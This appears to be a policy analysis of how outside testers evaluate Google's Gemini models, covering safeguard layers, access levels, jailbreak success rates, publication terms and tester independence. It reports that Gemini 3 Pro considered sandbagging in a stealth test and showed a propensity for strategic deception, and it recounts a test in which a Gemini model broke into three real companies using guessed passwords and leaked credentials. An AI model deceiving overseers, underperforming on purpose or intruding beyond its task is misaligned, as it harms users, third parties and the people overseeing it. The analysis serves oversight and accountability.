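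If a developer argues that nothing material changed, it could publish the scores behind that claim and how large a change it would have counted as material. Outsiders could then dispute the threshold, which they can't do now.

The strongest evidence would come from repeating part of the outside test on the final version, which need not take long for tests with single prompts. Suppose 1% of the answers in a test with 75,000 prompts were harmful, and the tester runs 5,000 of those prompts, chosen at random, on the final version. If nothing has changed, about 50 answers should be harmful, though the number would usually vary between 36 and 64 by chance. If the true rate has risen to 1.5%, the tester should expect about 75. Repeating one-fifteenth of the original test would therefore probably reveal that increase, provided the prompts are not mostly rewordings of one another.

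Agent tasks are slower, so the tester would have to choose among them. The best choices are tasks that the earlier version completed some of the time, because a modest gain in ability shows up there first. The same gain may not be enough to complete a task that the earlier version never came close to completing.

Testers could do some of this without the developer's help by running their prompts through the public API after release. They would have to work within ordinary quotas, and the public safety filters might block prompts that the earlier version had answered. A fall in harmful answers could then come from the filters rather than the model. For a clean comparison, the developer would have to give testers the final version with the same settings as before, even if only for a day or two.

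## Checking which safeguards were on during the tests

When a model gives no harmful answer, it may have been unable to produce one, or a safeguard may have stopped it. Testers can reliably tell which happened only if they can remove some of the safeguards. Google has described the settings for outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't describe them in its Gemini 3 Pro report.

### The layers that can stop a harmful answer

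Refusal training changes the model itself. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wants to prevent responses that help with an attack "in a concrete way", but accepts those that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. A model that follows these rules may answer a dangerous question in general terms and leave out the details that matter, rather than refuse openly.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for business customers, describes Gemini's content filters as "an independent layer from the model" and therefore robust against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards. This is plausible, because a separate filter may catch a jailbreak that works on the model, but the filters' robustness in practice needs to be tested.

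Customers can adjust these filters by choosing how probable or severe harmful content must be before a filter blocks it. "Filters off" could therefore mean that a tester chose the least restrictive customer settings, or that Google switched off every filter, including any that customers can't adjust.

Account monitoring comes after release. Google lists "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement" in the Argon report separately from training and from the safeguards that act while the model runs. Through monitoring, the developer can find a pattern across many requests that look harmless one by one, and then close the account. Monitoring may not stop the first harmful answer. Testers can learn little about it before release, since the model has no public users yet.

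### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What a tester can learn | What stays unknown | Outside tests of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product as sold, with all safeguards on | How often a user would get a harmful answer | Whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard stopped it | Possible for 1.5 Pro, because testers could leave the filters on |
| Filters off, refusal training in place | How often the model itself gives a harmful answer | What it could do if it never declined; how well the filters work | 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro |
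| Helpful-only model, filters off | What the model can do when it tries | How often the released model would comply; how well the filters work | None for 2.5 Pro; Google mentions none for 1.5 Pro |
| The model's internals | Evidence of how the model reached an answer, including signs that it was holding back | How well the filters and account monitoring work | None for 1.5 Pro or 2.5 Pro, because access was black-box |

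A test of Gemini 4 Neon illustrates the first row, assuming the tester left the filters at their normal settings. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests on released models, puts the chance of getting past Neon's safeguards in one attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The chemical figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. Over 20 independent attempts, Neon's chemical figure implies about a 69% chance of getting through at least once. These figures describe the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show which layer let a request through or how much the model could tell someone without safeguards.

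Access to internals is most useful when a model might be deliberately underperforming. The reasoning text that a model writes before it answers contains some of the same evidence. Google's staff read this text for Gemini 3 Pro and found cases where the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment. In one stealth test, it considered dropping its secret goal to avoid being stopped, called this "sandbagging", and decided against it. A tester who saw only the final output would have missed that. Google does not say in the report whether the outside testers could read the reasoning.

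A developer can also show testers how its safeguards work without exposing the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to the scores from the company's classifiers, the systems that judge whether content is harmful. With the scores, a tester can see whether a classifier came close to blocking a request that got through or rated it harmless, which helps in deciding where to test next.

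### The settings for each Gemini generation

According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, outside testers had a chat interface and an API, and could turn the safety filters down or off. This let them run the same prompts with and without filters and measure the difference. But a result from these tests is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which filter setting they used.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told the Future of Life Institute that the highest level of access was black-box, "with safety filters disabled (no inference-time mitigations)". Taken literally, "no inference-time mitigations" means that every filter that acts while the model runs was off, including those that customers can't adjust. But OpenAI's entry has the same wording, so Google probably picked a standard answer from the survey form. The answer also gives only the highest level of access that any tester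 had, so other testers of 2.5 Pro may have worked with the filters on.

Three other companies reported deeper access in the same survey. OpenAI (for GPT-5), xAI (for Grok 4) and the Chinese developer Z.ai (for GLM-4.6) each said that at least one outside tester had a helpful-only model or a base model, which is a model before the training that shapes its behavior. These answers are also self-reported, but they suggest that such access was practical for developers of large models in 2025.

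In its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, including the two appendices, Google does not state which safeguards were on during the outside tests. The appendices describe the tools and prompts used in Google's own cyberattack evaluations, and signs that the model detected it was being tested. These details don't justify assuming that outside testers worked under the same conditions.

Some remarks in the report hint at which safeguards were on. Google used the outside results as a baseline for later improvements, which suggests that some protections were not yet in place, but it doesn't specify which ones. It also writes that the outside tests confirmed that its approach to assessing and mitigating risks is effective. This claim is hard to assess without knowing whether the filters were on, because tests run with the filters off can't have confirmed that the filters work.

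Elsewhere in the report, Google writes that internal and external red teams continually test its safeguards, including against jailbreaks, and that it uses their feedback to improve the safeguards. Google gives no success rates for these tests and does not say whether the testers who assessed the model's dangerous capabilities took part.

The missing setting affects some findings on Gemini 3 Pro more than others:

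- In the 75,000-prompt test, the rate of overtly harmful answers was low. With filters on, that could be the filters' doing. With filters off, it would be evidence about the model.
- The model's weaker results on hard cyberattack tasks may partly reflect safeguards. If it declined some steps of the harder attacks, or a filter blocked them, it would look less able than it was.
- The finding that the model sometimes deceives strategically depends much less on the filters. Content filters look for harmful material, and a false report about finished work would seldom contain any.

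Readers can look for the safeguard settings used with Gemini 4 Argon in the passages on outside testing in Google's safety report, including the entries for individual risks on pages 30, 38 and 52. The setting for one risk may not apply to the others, because a developer can remove the safeguards for one risk and leave the rest in place.

Zorz reported that the defenders who first used Argon had no cyber guardrails, but this doesn't imply that they could get help with biological weapons. Even for cyberattacks, it's unclear what Google removed, because the Gemini 3 Pro report uses "guardrails" for both filters and refusal training. The defenders may have had the ordinary model without filters, or a version trained to refuse less. Either way, their access doesn't show what access safety testers had.

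### Separating ability from compliance

Suppose that a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests with the filters off and gets usable answers to 100 of them, or 10%. Let *c* be the share of requests that the model is able to answer usefully, and *r* the share of those that it agrees to answer. The tester has measured only the product:

*c* × *r* = 0.10

A model that answers 10% of the requests might be able to answer only 10% and always comply, or it might be able to answer 50% and comply with a fifth of them (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10). Any ability *c* from 10% to 100% fits this result if the compliance rate *r* is 0.10/*c*, so the tester has a minimum for the model's ability but no maximum.

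The two models carry very different risks. If someone bypasses the refusal training, the more capable model will answer five times as many requests, while the less capable one will answer no more than before.

Counting refusals helps a little. If the model openly declined 800 of 1,000 requests and gave usable answers to half of the rest, a tester might guess that it could have answered half of the 800 too. But the model may refuse the most dangerous requests most often, and those may also be the hardest to answer. It may also appear to comply but give a vague answer, which the tester would count as a lack of ability. Testing a helpful-only model avoids these problems, because *r* is then close to 1 and the share of usable answers is close to *c*.

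This problem affects the outside findings on chemical and biological risks in Gemini 3 Pro. The testers said the model was of little value to less trained users because its answers lacked detail and novelty. The model may have lacked the detailed knowledge. But Google's rules allow abstract or generic answers on dangerous subjects, so a model that had the knowledge and followed the rules would have given much the same impression. The finding is reassuring about how this version would answer a user who asked in the ways the testers did, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

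Filters add a third unknown. Let *f* be the share of usable harmful answers that the filters would stop. The share that reaches a user of the released product is then

*c* × *r* × (1 − *f*)

With filters off, the tester in the example measured 10%. If the filters stop 95% of those answers, users get 0.5%. If they stop only 20%, users get 8%. The filters-off result is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't measure *f*. It doesn't measure the effect of account monitoring either. It does show how well refusal training holds up, but only against the kinds of requests the tester tried.

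A reader with results from all three tests could work out each factor. If the helpful-only model gave usable answers to 50% of requests, the released model with its filters off to 10%, and the released product to 0.5%, then the released model would comply with a fifth of the requests it can answer, and the filters would stop 95% of the usable answers it would otherwise give. This assumes that the three tests used the same requests and that the helpful-only model is as able as the released one.

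Filters-off testing is still a sensible choice when a tester has access to only one setting. If the model gives almost no harmful answers without filters, adding them should not increase that number. But if a filters-off test finds harmful answers, the filters need testing too. Outside testers often find weaknesses in safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Gemini. That summary does not specify which Gemini version was tested or which layer failed.

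### The case for publishing results before and after mitigations

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, argue that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards (mitigations). In their view, the earlier results show how bad things could get if the safeguards fail, for example because someone steals the model's weights, and the later results show whether the safeguards work.

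Each set of results can mislead without the other. A model may seem safe only because it is not very capable, and then nobody knows whether the safeguards would be good enough for a stronger successor. Or the safeguards may seem strong, but nobody knows how much the model's safety depends on them.

The researchers tried this on four models available at the time. They had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related chemistry that were harmless enough not to trigger filters. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

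| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge and differed only on the compliance test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both rarely complied, but o1 had more knowledge, so a failure of its safeguards would be more serious. Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

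Testers who can't get a helpful-only model can easily use this method instead, but it measures only knowledge. Google makes the same point in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where it says the information in multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

In July 2025, Bowen and colleagues also judged that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5, now an old model, covered only results from after mitigations and gave limited detail on methods. This is consistent with outside testers being able to switch off the filters on 1.5 Pro. Refusal training is a mitigation too, so a test with the filters off is only partly a test "before mitigations".

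Google's later reports have moved toward covering both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives results for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards, but has no figures on how well the safeguards hold. The Argon report has a separate section on safeguards against misuse, starting on page 55, with entries on coverage and robustness to attack, and subsections on cyberattack and on chemical and biological harm. This is close to the division that Bowen and colleagues asked for. To meet their request in full, the capability results would also have to come from a version without refusal training, which a reader would need to check.

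They also recommend giving government institutes access, under strict security, to model versions from before mitigations were applied. The EU's Code of Practice similarly lists access to versions with the fewest safety mitigations as an example of adequate access for outside evaluators.

### Reasons for restricting deeper access

The most serious worry about sharing a model's internals is theft of the weights. Someone who had them could run the model without Google's filters or account monitoring and train away its refusals, and Google could not take the model back. Google protects the weights of Gemini 3 Pro with measures such as access controls, physical security and threat detection, but most of that protection would not cover a copy on a tester's computers.

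This is a weaker argument against sharing a helpful-only model, because testers can use one through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The main danger is that the model gives its most dangerous answers to anyone who has the login, so a stolen password could be enough to misuse it. The tester's records would also contain those answers. Privacy terms can make misuse harder to notice. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it did not log testers' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro or the model's replies.

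The developer also has to produce and run an extra version of the model, possibly for only a few testers. That version is a different checkpoint from the released one, so the developer has to show that the two are equally capable.

These are good reasons to limit who gets deeper access and under what security, but not to refuse it to every tester. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai all reported giving it to someone. Google gave selected defenders a version of Argon with fewer protections against cyberattack, where misuse could also do serious damage.

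A developer that does not want dangerous answers to leave its systems could run the tester's tasks on a helpful-only model itself and return only the scores. The tester would then have to trust the developer to run the tasks properly, and could not read the answers to find out why the model failed. The developer could let a few vetted testers read the answers on its premises, but the work would be slower and the testers would still have to trust that the tasks were run properly.

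## Checking who received the findings and who decided what was published

Usually, an outside tester reports its findings to Google, Google's experts judge how serious they are, and Google writes the published account. A reader has to distinguish what the tester observed from what Google concluded, and find out whether the tester was free to publish its own account.

### What testers handed over to Google

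Google's answers about test data for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey seem at first to contradict each other. Google said it neither logged nor kept the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, but it also said its experts reviewed outputs after receiving "all analyses, raw data, and evaluation materials".

Both statements can be true, because Google could see test prompts without logging them. Google says its servers did not automatically record requests and answers. But testers keep their own records, and according to Google's entry, they shared prompts and responses "where agreed" so that Google could assess and reduce risks.

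It is unclear how much Google received. "Where agreed" suggests that a tester could refuse to share, so "all" may mean that every tester agreed, or it may cover only what they chose to share.

This matters most to a tester that wants to reuse its questions. If Google has them, they could end up in the training data of a later model, even by accident, and that model would do better on the test than on similar requests from the public. Nothing in Google's accounts suggests this has happened. The EU's Code of Practice guards against it by barring developers from storing or analyzing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. In the double-blind pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe, Google can't see the questions.

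Sharing raw data also lets Google repeat a result, check whether a broken test environment caused it, and fix the problem. It can do this sooner if testers report while they are still working. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, the outside groups regularly checked in with Google's teams to present their work and get feedback on what to evaluate next. Google could learn of a problem weeks before the tests ended, but it could also influence what the groups tested next. Google mentions no such check-ins in its survey entry on 2.5 Pro or its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

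For 2.5 Pro, Google's experts then rated the severity of the outputs under the company's own safety frameworks and Critical Capability Levels, and wrote the reports internally. Suppose a tester gets the model to describe most of the steps for making a toxic chemical. The tester might call this serious because the steps are correct, while Google might rate it as minor because anyone can find them in a textbook. Both ratings could be reasonable, but the public would see only Google's, and nobody outside could compare the two without the raw data.

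Google also decides internally whether to release a model, through Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, according to an update on its responsible-AI work (Google, 2026). In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google writes that it based its safety assessment on both internal and external results, but it gives no example of an outside finding that delayed the launch or led to a change in the model.

### Whether governments received the findings

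A government institute that tests a model has its own results and doesn't need Google to pass them on. This applies to the UK AI Security Institute, and to the US officials who had early access to Gemini 4 Argon if they used that access for testing.

It is less clear whether governments also see what private testers find. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google describes how its own staff reviewed the outside findings but doesn't mention sharing them with any government. It may have shared them privately.

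Google and other companies signed public AI safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which included a promise to share details too sensitive for publication with their home governments. For Google, that means the United States, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Fortune asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to US or British government evaluators and got no direct answer.

The technology site Dataconomy reported that Google reserves some of its safety evaluation findings for a separate audit. If the auditor is outside Google, it would be another recipient of those findings. The report is weak evidence about what happens to outside testers' results, because it is a brief remark in a secondary source and concerns safety evaluations in general.

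### What outside testers found in Gemini 3 Pro

The Gemini 3 Pro report contains Google's fullest account of outside findings on that model. The table separates the testers' results from Google's interpretation of them, although both are in Google's words.

| Risk | What the testers did | What they found | Google's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Red teaming based on scenarios | May save time for trained users; minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained ones | Consistent with internal evaluations |
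| Radiological and nuclear | "A series of evaluations" | Moderate potential for misuse, on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic | Consistent with internal evaluations |
| Cyberattack | Realistic attack tasks, with human performance for comparison | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks; weaker on hard tasks than on easy ones | Consistent with internal evaluations |
| Extremism and harm to democracy | About 75,000 prompts | A low rate of overtly harmful answers | A "useful complement" to internal evaluations |
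| Sabotage of AI research | A set of evaluations | More able than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful at complex sabotage; unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own | Agreed; consistent with internal evaluations |
| Deception | Situations in which the model could gain by deceiving, scheming or sabotaging | A "substantial propensity" for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances | May affect users in rare situations; severe harm very unlikely |

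Several of these results are unfavorable. In the month it launched its new model, Google disclosed that outside testers had found the model more capable of sabotage than earlier ones and inclined to deceive in some settings. This counts against the suspicion that Google publishes only flattering results, but nobody outside the company has a list of the findings to check whether it published every unfavorable one.

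At least one result seems to be missing. Google writes that the deception tests had two parts. One measured how readily the model deceives users or developers about what it has done, and the other measured how readily it sabotages research when nobody is monitoring it. The "substantial propensity" finding comes from the first part, and Google gives no separate result for the second in that passage. The sabotage finding elsewhere in the report is about whether the model could sabotage research, not whether it tends to.

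Google reports the size of the large prompt test but describes the rate of harmful answers only as "low", which could mean 1% (about 750 answers) or 0.1% (about 75). The testers counted these answers with their own automated classifier. Subject experts had validated it, but Google doesn't report how often it was wrong. The word "overtly" also leaves open the possibility that some answers were harmful in subtler ways, such as a slanted account of an election that never openly calls for anything.

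### What "consistent with internal evaluations" leaves out

Google describes four of the six outside results as consistent with its own. This agreement is some evidence that the results are correct, because the outside groups chose their own methods, and different methods are less likely to share a mistake. But readers can easily read too much into Google's description.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer did its own evaluation and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, they test the developer's safety claims with different methods. The outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro were robustness assessments. "Consistent" therefore means that Google compared the two sets of results and saw no conflict, not that the testers checked Google's evaluations and found them sound.

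The phrase also hides differences. According to the outside passage, the model's answers on radiological and nuclear risks were not actionable or complete enough to help much. In its own red teaming, Google found that answers on nuclear topics were "generally accurate and actionable" but offered little beyond what was already on the web. Both findings suggest a limited risk, but for different reasons. A model whose answers are already actionable and only lack novelty could become dangerous quite quickly by adding a few new details, while one whose answers are incomplete may need to improve more first.

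Google's experts and the outside testers also used different scales. Google's experts judged that the model gave "minimal uplift", meaning very little help beyond what a person could get from the internet. The outside testers rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", one step above "minimal" on their scale. The two ratings may well be compatible, since help beyond the internet differs from potential for misuse. But Google doesn't explain how it compared them, so a reader can't tell which outside rating Google would have considered inconsistent with its own.

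The testers and Google measured different things on cyberattacks. The testers compared the model's speed with that of people on tasks such as basic reverse engineering, working out how a program functions without its source code. Google counted the challenges the model solved in at least one attempt, and it allowed Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 53% chance of solving a challenge by that measure. This is a sensible way to look for rare but dangerous successes, but it doesn't measure speed. The agreement between the two sets of results is probably about the general pattern that the model does better on easier tasks.

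Agreement between two tests is less informative when both have the same weakness, such as failing to detect knowledge of chemical weapons that refusal training hides. A reader needs the success rates, number of attempts and settings for both tests to judge whether the second result adds anything.

### How Google answered the deception finding

Google's experts reviewed the deception tests and concluded that the behavior could affect users in rare situations when the model works as an agent. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Google did not describe the deception result as consistent with its own evaluations.

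The testers measured how often the model deceives in a certain kind of situation, while Google estimated how often such situations come up when it called them rare. The number of deceptions in real use depends on both. If, for illustration, the model deceived in 30% of these situations and one agent task in 1,000 created one, a million tasks would produce about 300 deceptions. Google gives neither number, so the deception could be a small nuisance or a regular problem for businesses that rely on the model's reports of its own work.

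Google has some evidence for ruling out severe harm. It argues that a model can't cause severe harm through sabotage, whatever its tendencies, without both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

This is the reasoning behind what Google DeepMind calls a scheming inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines an example that Google DeepMind published in 2025. The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, had limited contact with the company, and found what they describe as important concerns. Their findings mean that the general argument isn't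 settled, but they don't show that Google misjudged the result of the deception test on Gemini 3 Pro, which the reviewers didn't examine.

Google also has to make this argument again for each new model. Situational awareness jumped with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google's reassurance about that model depends more heavily on its being poor at stealth. If a later model improves at stealth too, a tendency to deceive that seemed harmless in Gemini 3 Pro could become a serious problem.

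### Where to find the findings on Gemini 4

Readers can compare Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3 Pro by starting with the entries on outside testing in Argon's safety report and checking whether Google again calls the results consistent or now gives both sets of numbers.

Those entries cover CBRN, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The outside findings on sabotage and deception correspond most closely to the chapter on loss of control, which begins on page 63 and includes an alignment assessment starting on page 90.

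### A test result that became public through the press

Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies in May 2026, while the outside evaluation company Irregular was testing it. Google did not plan to publish this result.

The model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company. The company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found login details in a public code repository and used them to reach protected systems. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

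The news then moved slowly:

- Irregular notified the AI companies concerned in late July, about two months after the incidents.
- Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.
- By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents from Irregular's tests.

Google told Sabin that its security team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. It did not say when it had contacted the companies. Google had decided against public disclosure, which it felt the incidents did not require, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

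Google's view has some merit. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents at the four companies were largely one problem at one supplier rather than four models escaping control. The Gemini model was carrying out the exercise it had been given, and Irregular has since fixed the fault. Publishing the details before the affected companies had secured their systems could also have helped other attackers.

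These are reasons to delay disclosure and explain the incident carefully, but they don't justify keeping it private permanently. The incident provided useful evidence about the model, including that it could get into real systems with basic techniques and that it stopped once it understood where it was. The second fact was in Google's favor. Outsiders could not weigh either fact until the press reported the incident.

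The two months before Irregular notified anyone may matter more for safety. If Google released the tested version in that time, it did so without knowing what had happened. Sabin doesn't identify the version, so readers can't check whether Google released it then. An agreement between a developer and a tester could set one deadline for reporting serious incidents and another for making them public.

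### Whether testers may publish their own results

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey records publication terms for four other developers but none for Google.

| Developer and model | When outside testers may publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | For tests before release, after review and with approval; for independent tests of the released model, without approval |
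| xAI, Grok 4 | After the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | After release, without approval |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not recorded |

The missing entry doesn't prove that Google forbids publication. Google may have left the question unanswered, or it may agree on terms with each tester separately, as it does for query quotas. A government institute may also have different terms from a company that Google pays. The entry does record that Google's staff wrote the reports.

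Among the rights in the table, permission to publish tests of a released model adds little, because outsiders can test a public model anyway. The right to publish pre-release results matters more, because testers may have had weaker safeguards or longer access than the public. Of the four developers that reported terms, only Z.ai said that testers could publish without its approval and set no separate rule for pre-release results.

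A company reviewing outside testers' findings might rightly remove a recipe for a nerve agent, or it might remove a sentence that makes its model look bad. Readers can't tell which unless the published text marks each cut and explains it. Review can still allow a full account. For example, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a complete report on GPT-5 even though OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before publishing pre-release results.

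OpenAI has also been more open about the terms. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it committed to publishing the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers. If Google did the same, readers would know whether a tester said nothing because it had nothing to add or because it wasn't allowed to speak.

Until then, the best places to look for independent confirmation are the publications of the testers Google has named: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute. A useful account would include the Gemini version and whether the testing took place before or after release. A tester's later experiment on the public model can't confirm what Google reported about an earlier version.

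### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's critics argued about these questions in public for five months in 2025. Google had released the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, compiled a timeline of what followed. PauseAI was a party to the dispute, but most of the timeline's entries concern public statements and documents that others can check.

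On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release, but Google did not answer the questions about government testers. Fortune judged that Google might be breaking another of its Seoul commitments, to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing its models' risks.

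Google published a model card on 16 April, when it made the preview version available. The card did not mention outside testing. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, said the card might contain so little because Google had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or because it had adopted a policy of holding back the results until the model was available to all its users. Google replied that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

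Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that a sparse report weeks after launch made it impossible to verify Google's public commitments, according to Dataconomy. People had been using the model for about three weeks by then, so the report could not have informed the decision to release it, however detailed it was.

On 28 April, Google updated the card to mention "third party external testers", without naming them. Google later disclosed that the outside testers had evaluated Preview 05-06, whose name suggests a date of 6 May, eight days after the update. They may have received that version before the public did, or started on an earlier one. The card may also have described tests that had not finished. Any of these would be reasonable, but each implies something different about what outsiders had checked by the end of April.

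The fuller report, *Gemini 2.5*, followed in June. It described the outside testing but still did not name the testers. In August, a group of British lawmakers criticized Google DeepMind in an open letter. They treated the failure to identify the testers as a breach of Google's commitments, and asked who tests its models and for exact timelines of the tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. This addressed part of what Fortune had asked in April. But Google didn't say when the tests took place, so readers can't tell whether the institute had the model before the public did, or whether any test could have influenced the release. The lawmakers therefore had good reason to ask for exact timelines.

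The dispute was also about whether an experimental version counts as a release. If it does, Google published its first card three weeks late rather than on the day of the release. Counting it seems better for judging risk, because a model can cause harm as soon as the public can use it, whatever the developer calls it.

Google published the Gemini 3 Pro model card and safety results together with the model, an improvement on the previous generation. Zvi Mowshowitz gave Google credit for this in thezvi but was still disappointed by the lack of information about outside testing.

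### What confidentiality protects

Developers and testers have good reasons to keep parts of their work private. A full record of a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build one. Publishing a jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it, and test questions are much less useful once they are public. Testers may also learn before a launch about features that competitors would like to copy. OpenAI says it requires approval to protect confidential information, and the EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Without such rules, developers would probably share less with testers.

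None of this is a strong reason to withhold the basic facts of a test after the model is released. The tester's name, the dates, the model version and the safeguard settings don't help anyone build a weapon. Some testers may not want to be named, for example because they work on sensitive subjects for governments. In that case, the developer could say so and still publish the other facts.

Named testers can also confirm the developer's account. On the day of release, each tester could publish a short statement that the dates, version and settings are correct and that the developer's summary is fair. This would take little time and reveal no dangerous details. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI already shows testers its summary of their findings before release so that they can check the facts. But OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its own document, so a public statement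 from the tester would be stronger evidence.

California law requires less than this. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The summary must include "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Developers may leave out some information, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety.

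A developer could probably meet the law's requirement about evaluators in a sentence or two. The law doesn't explicitly require the developer to name them, give the dates or the model version, or let them publish. Google's account of outside testing in the Gemini 3 Pro report, published before the law took effect, already contains more than the law seems to require.

SB 53 could matter more for updates such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released after the law took effect. The model card for 3.1 Pro doesn't mention the outside testing of the model. The law required Google to disclose that testing only if 3.1 Pro counts as a new or substantially modified model, and Google could have done so in another document.

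## Judging whether the testers were independent

Google has described its outside testers as independent since the first Gemini technical report. But a tester can be free of a developer's influence in one part of the work and depend on the developer in another. A reader can check seven parts separately:

- Who selects the tester?
- Who pays, and how much of the tester's income comes from the developer?
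- Who sets the method, including the tasks and the scoring?
- Who controls access to the model, including its version, its safeguards and the time allowed?
- Who sees the test questions and the model's answers?
- Who interprets the results and decides how serious they are?
- Who may publish, and in whose words?

Suppose a university laboratory tests a model with its own grant money and its own tasks, but uses the developer's API and needs the developer's approval to publish. Calling the laboratory "independent" or "not independent" would hide which parts of the evaluation the developer controlled.

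### Google's case for its arrangements

Google told the Future of Life Institute that, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it selects outside organizations for their expertise, lets them choose their own methods and pays them for their time. There are good reasons for all three practices.

Testers need expertise because a layperson can't tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that few outside organizations can rigorously and securely assess the most advanced models. Google may therefore have only a handful of testers to choose from for some risks.

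But by choosing the experts, Google also chose which risks they examined. The testers of 2.5 Pro covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, CBRN and societal risk. A serious flaw in another area might have gone unnoticed because Google had invited nobody to look there. It also matters whether Google stopped inviting any tester after an unwelcome result. A list of current testers wouldn't show that, and Google did not publish even a list for 2.5 Pro.

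The testers chose their own methods, which ranged from exploring the model by hand to automated tests with numerical scores. This freedom is valuable because a developer's staff tend to look for the failures they already have in mind. Isaac and colleagues similarly say that Google uses outside partners to find blind spots. Still, the testers' choices were limited by a cap on queries and by black-box access, which ruled out studying the model's internal activity.

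Google says it pays testers for their time, which suggests that the fee doesn't depend on the result. Payment still looks like the strongest reason to doubt the testers' independence, but if developers paid nothing, only groups with other funding could afford weeks of skilled work.

The prospect of another contract might still put pressure on a tester. The pressure depends on how much the tester relies on the income, and Google gave no amounts in its answers. A hypothetical fee of $200,000 would be 1% of the income of an organization that takes in $20 million a year, but 40% for one that takes in $500,000. The smaller organization could hardly afford to lose Google as a customer, even if Google never threatened to leave. Multi-year contracts, or a common fund that paid testers on behalf of many developers, would reduce this pressure.

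### Why freedom of method doesn't secure free reporting

Even if Google's account is accurate, critics can object that the testers' freedom ends when they hand over their results. For 2.5 Pro, Google's experts then rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports. Barrett and colleagues warn that when developers write their own safety cases, confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect the quality of the argument. The same concern applies when a developer summarizes outside testers' results.

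The summary can mislead even if everything in it is accurate. In a made-up example, a tester runs 200 cyberattack tasks, 50 in each of four categories. The model completes one, two and three tasks in the first three categories and 20 in the fourth. The developer could accurately report an overall success rate of 13%, while the tester might prefer to report the 40% success rate in the fourth category, which would worry a reader much more.

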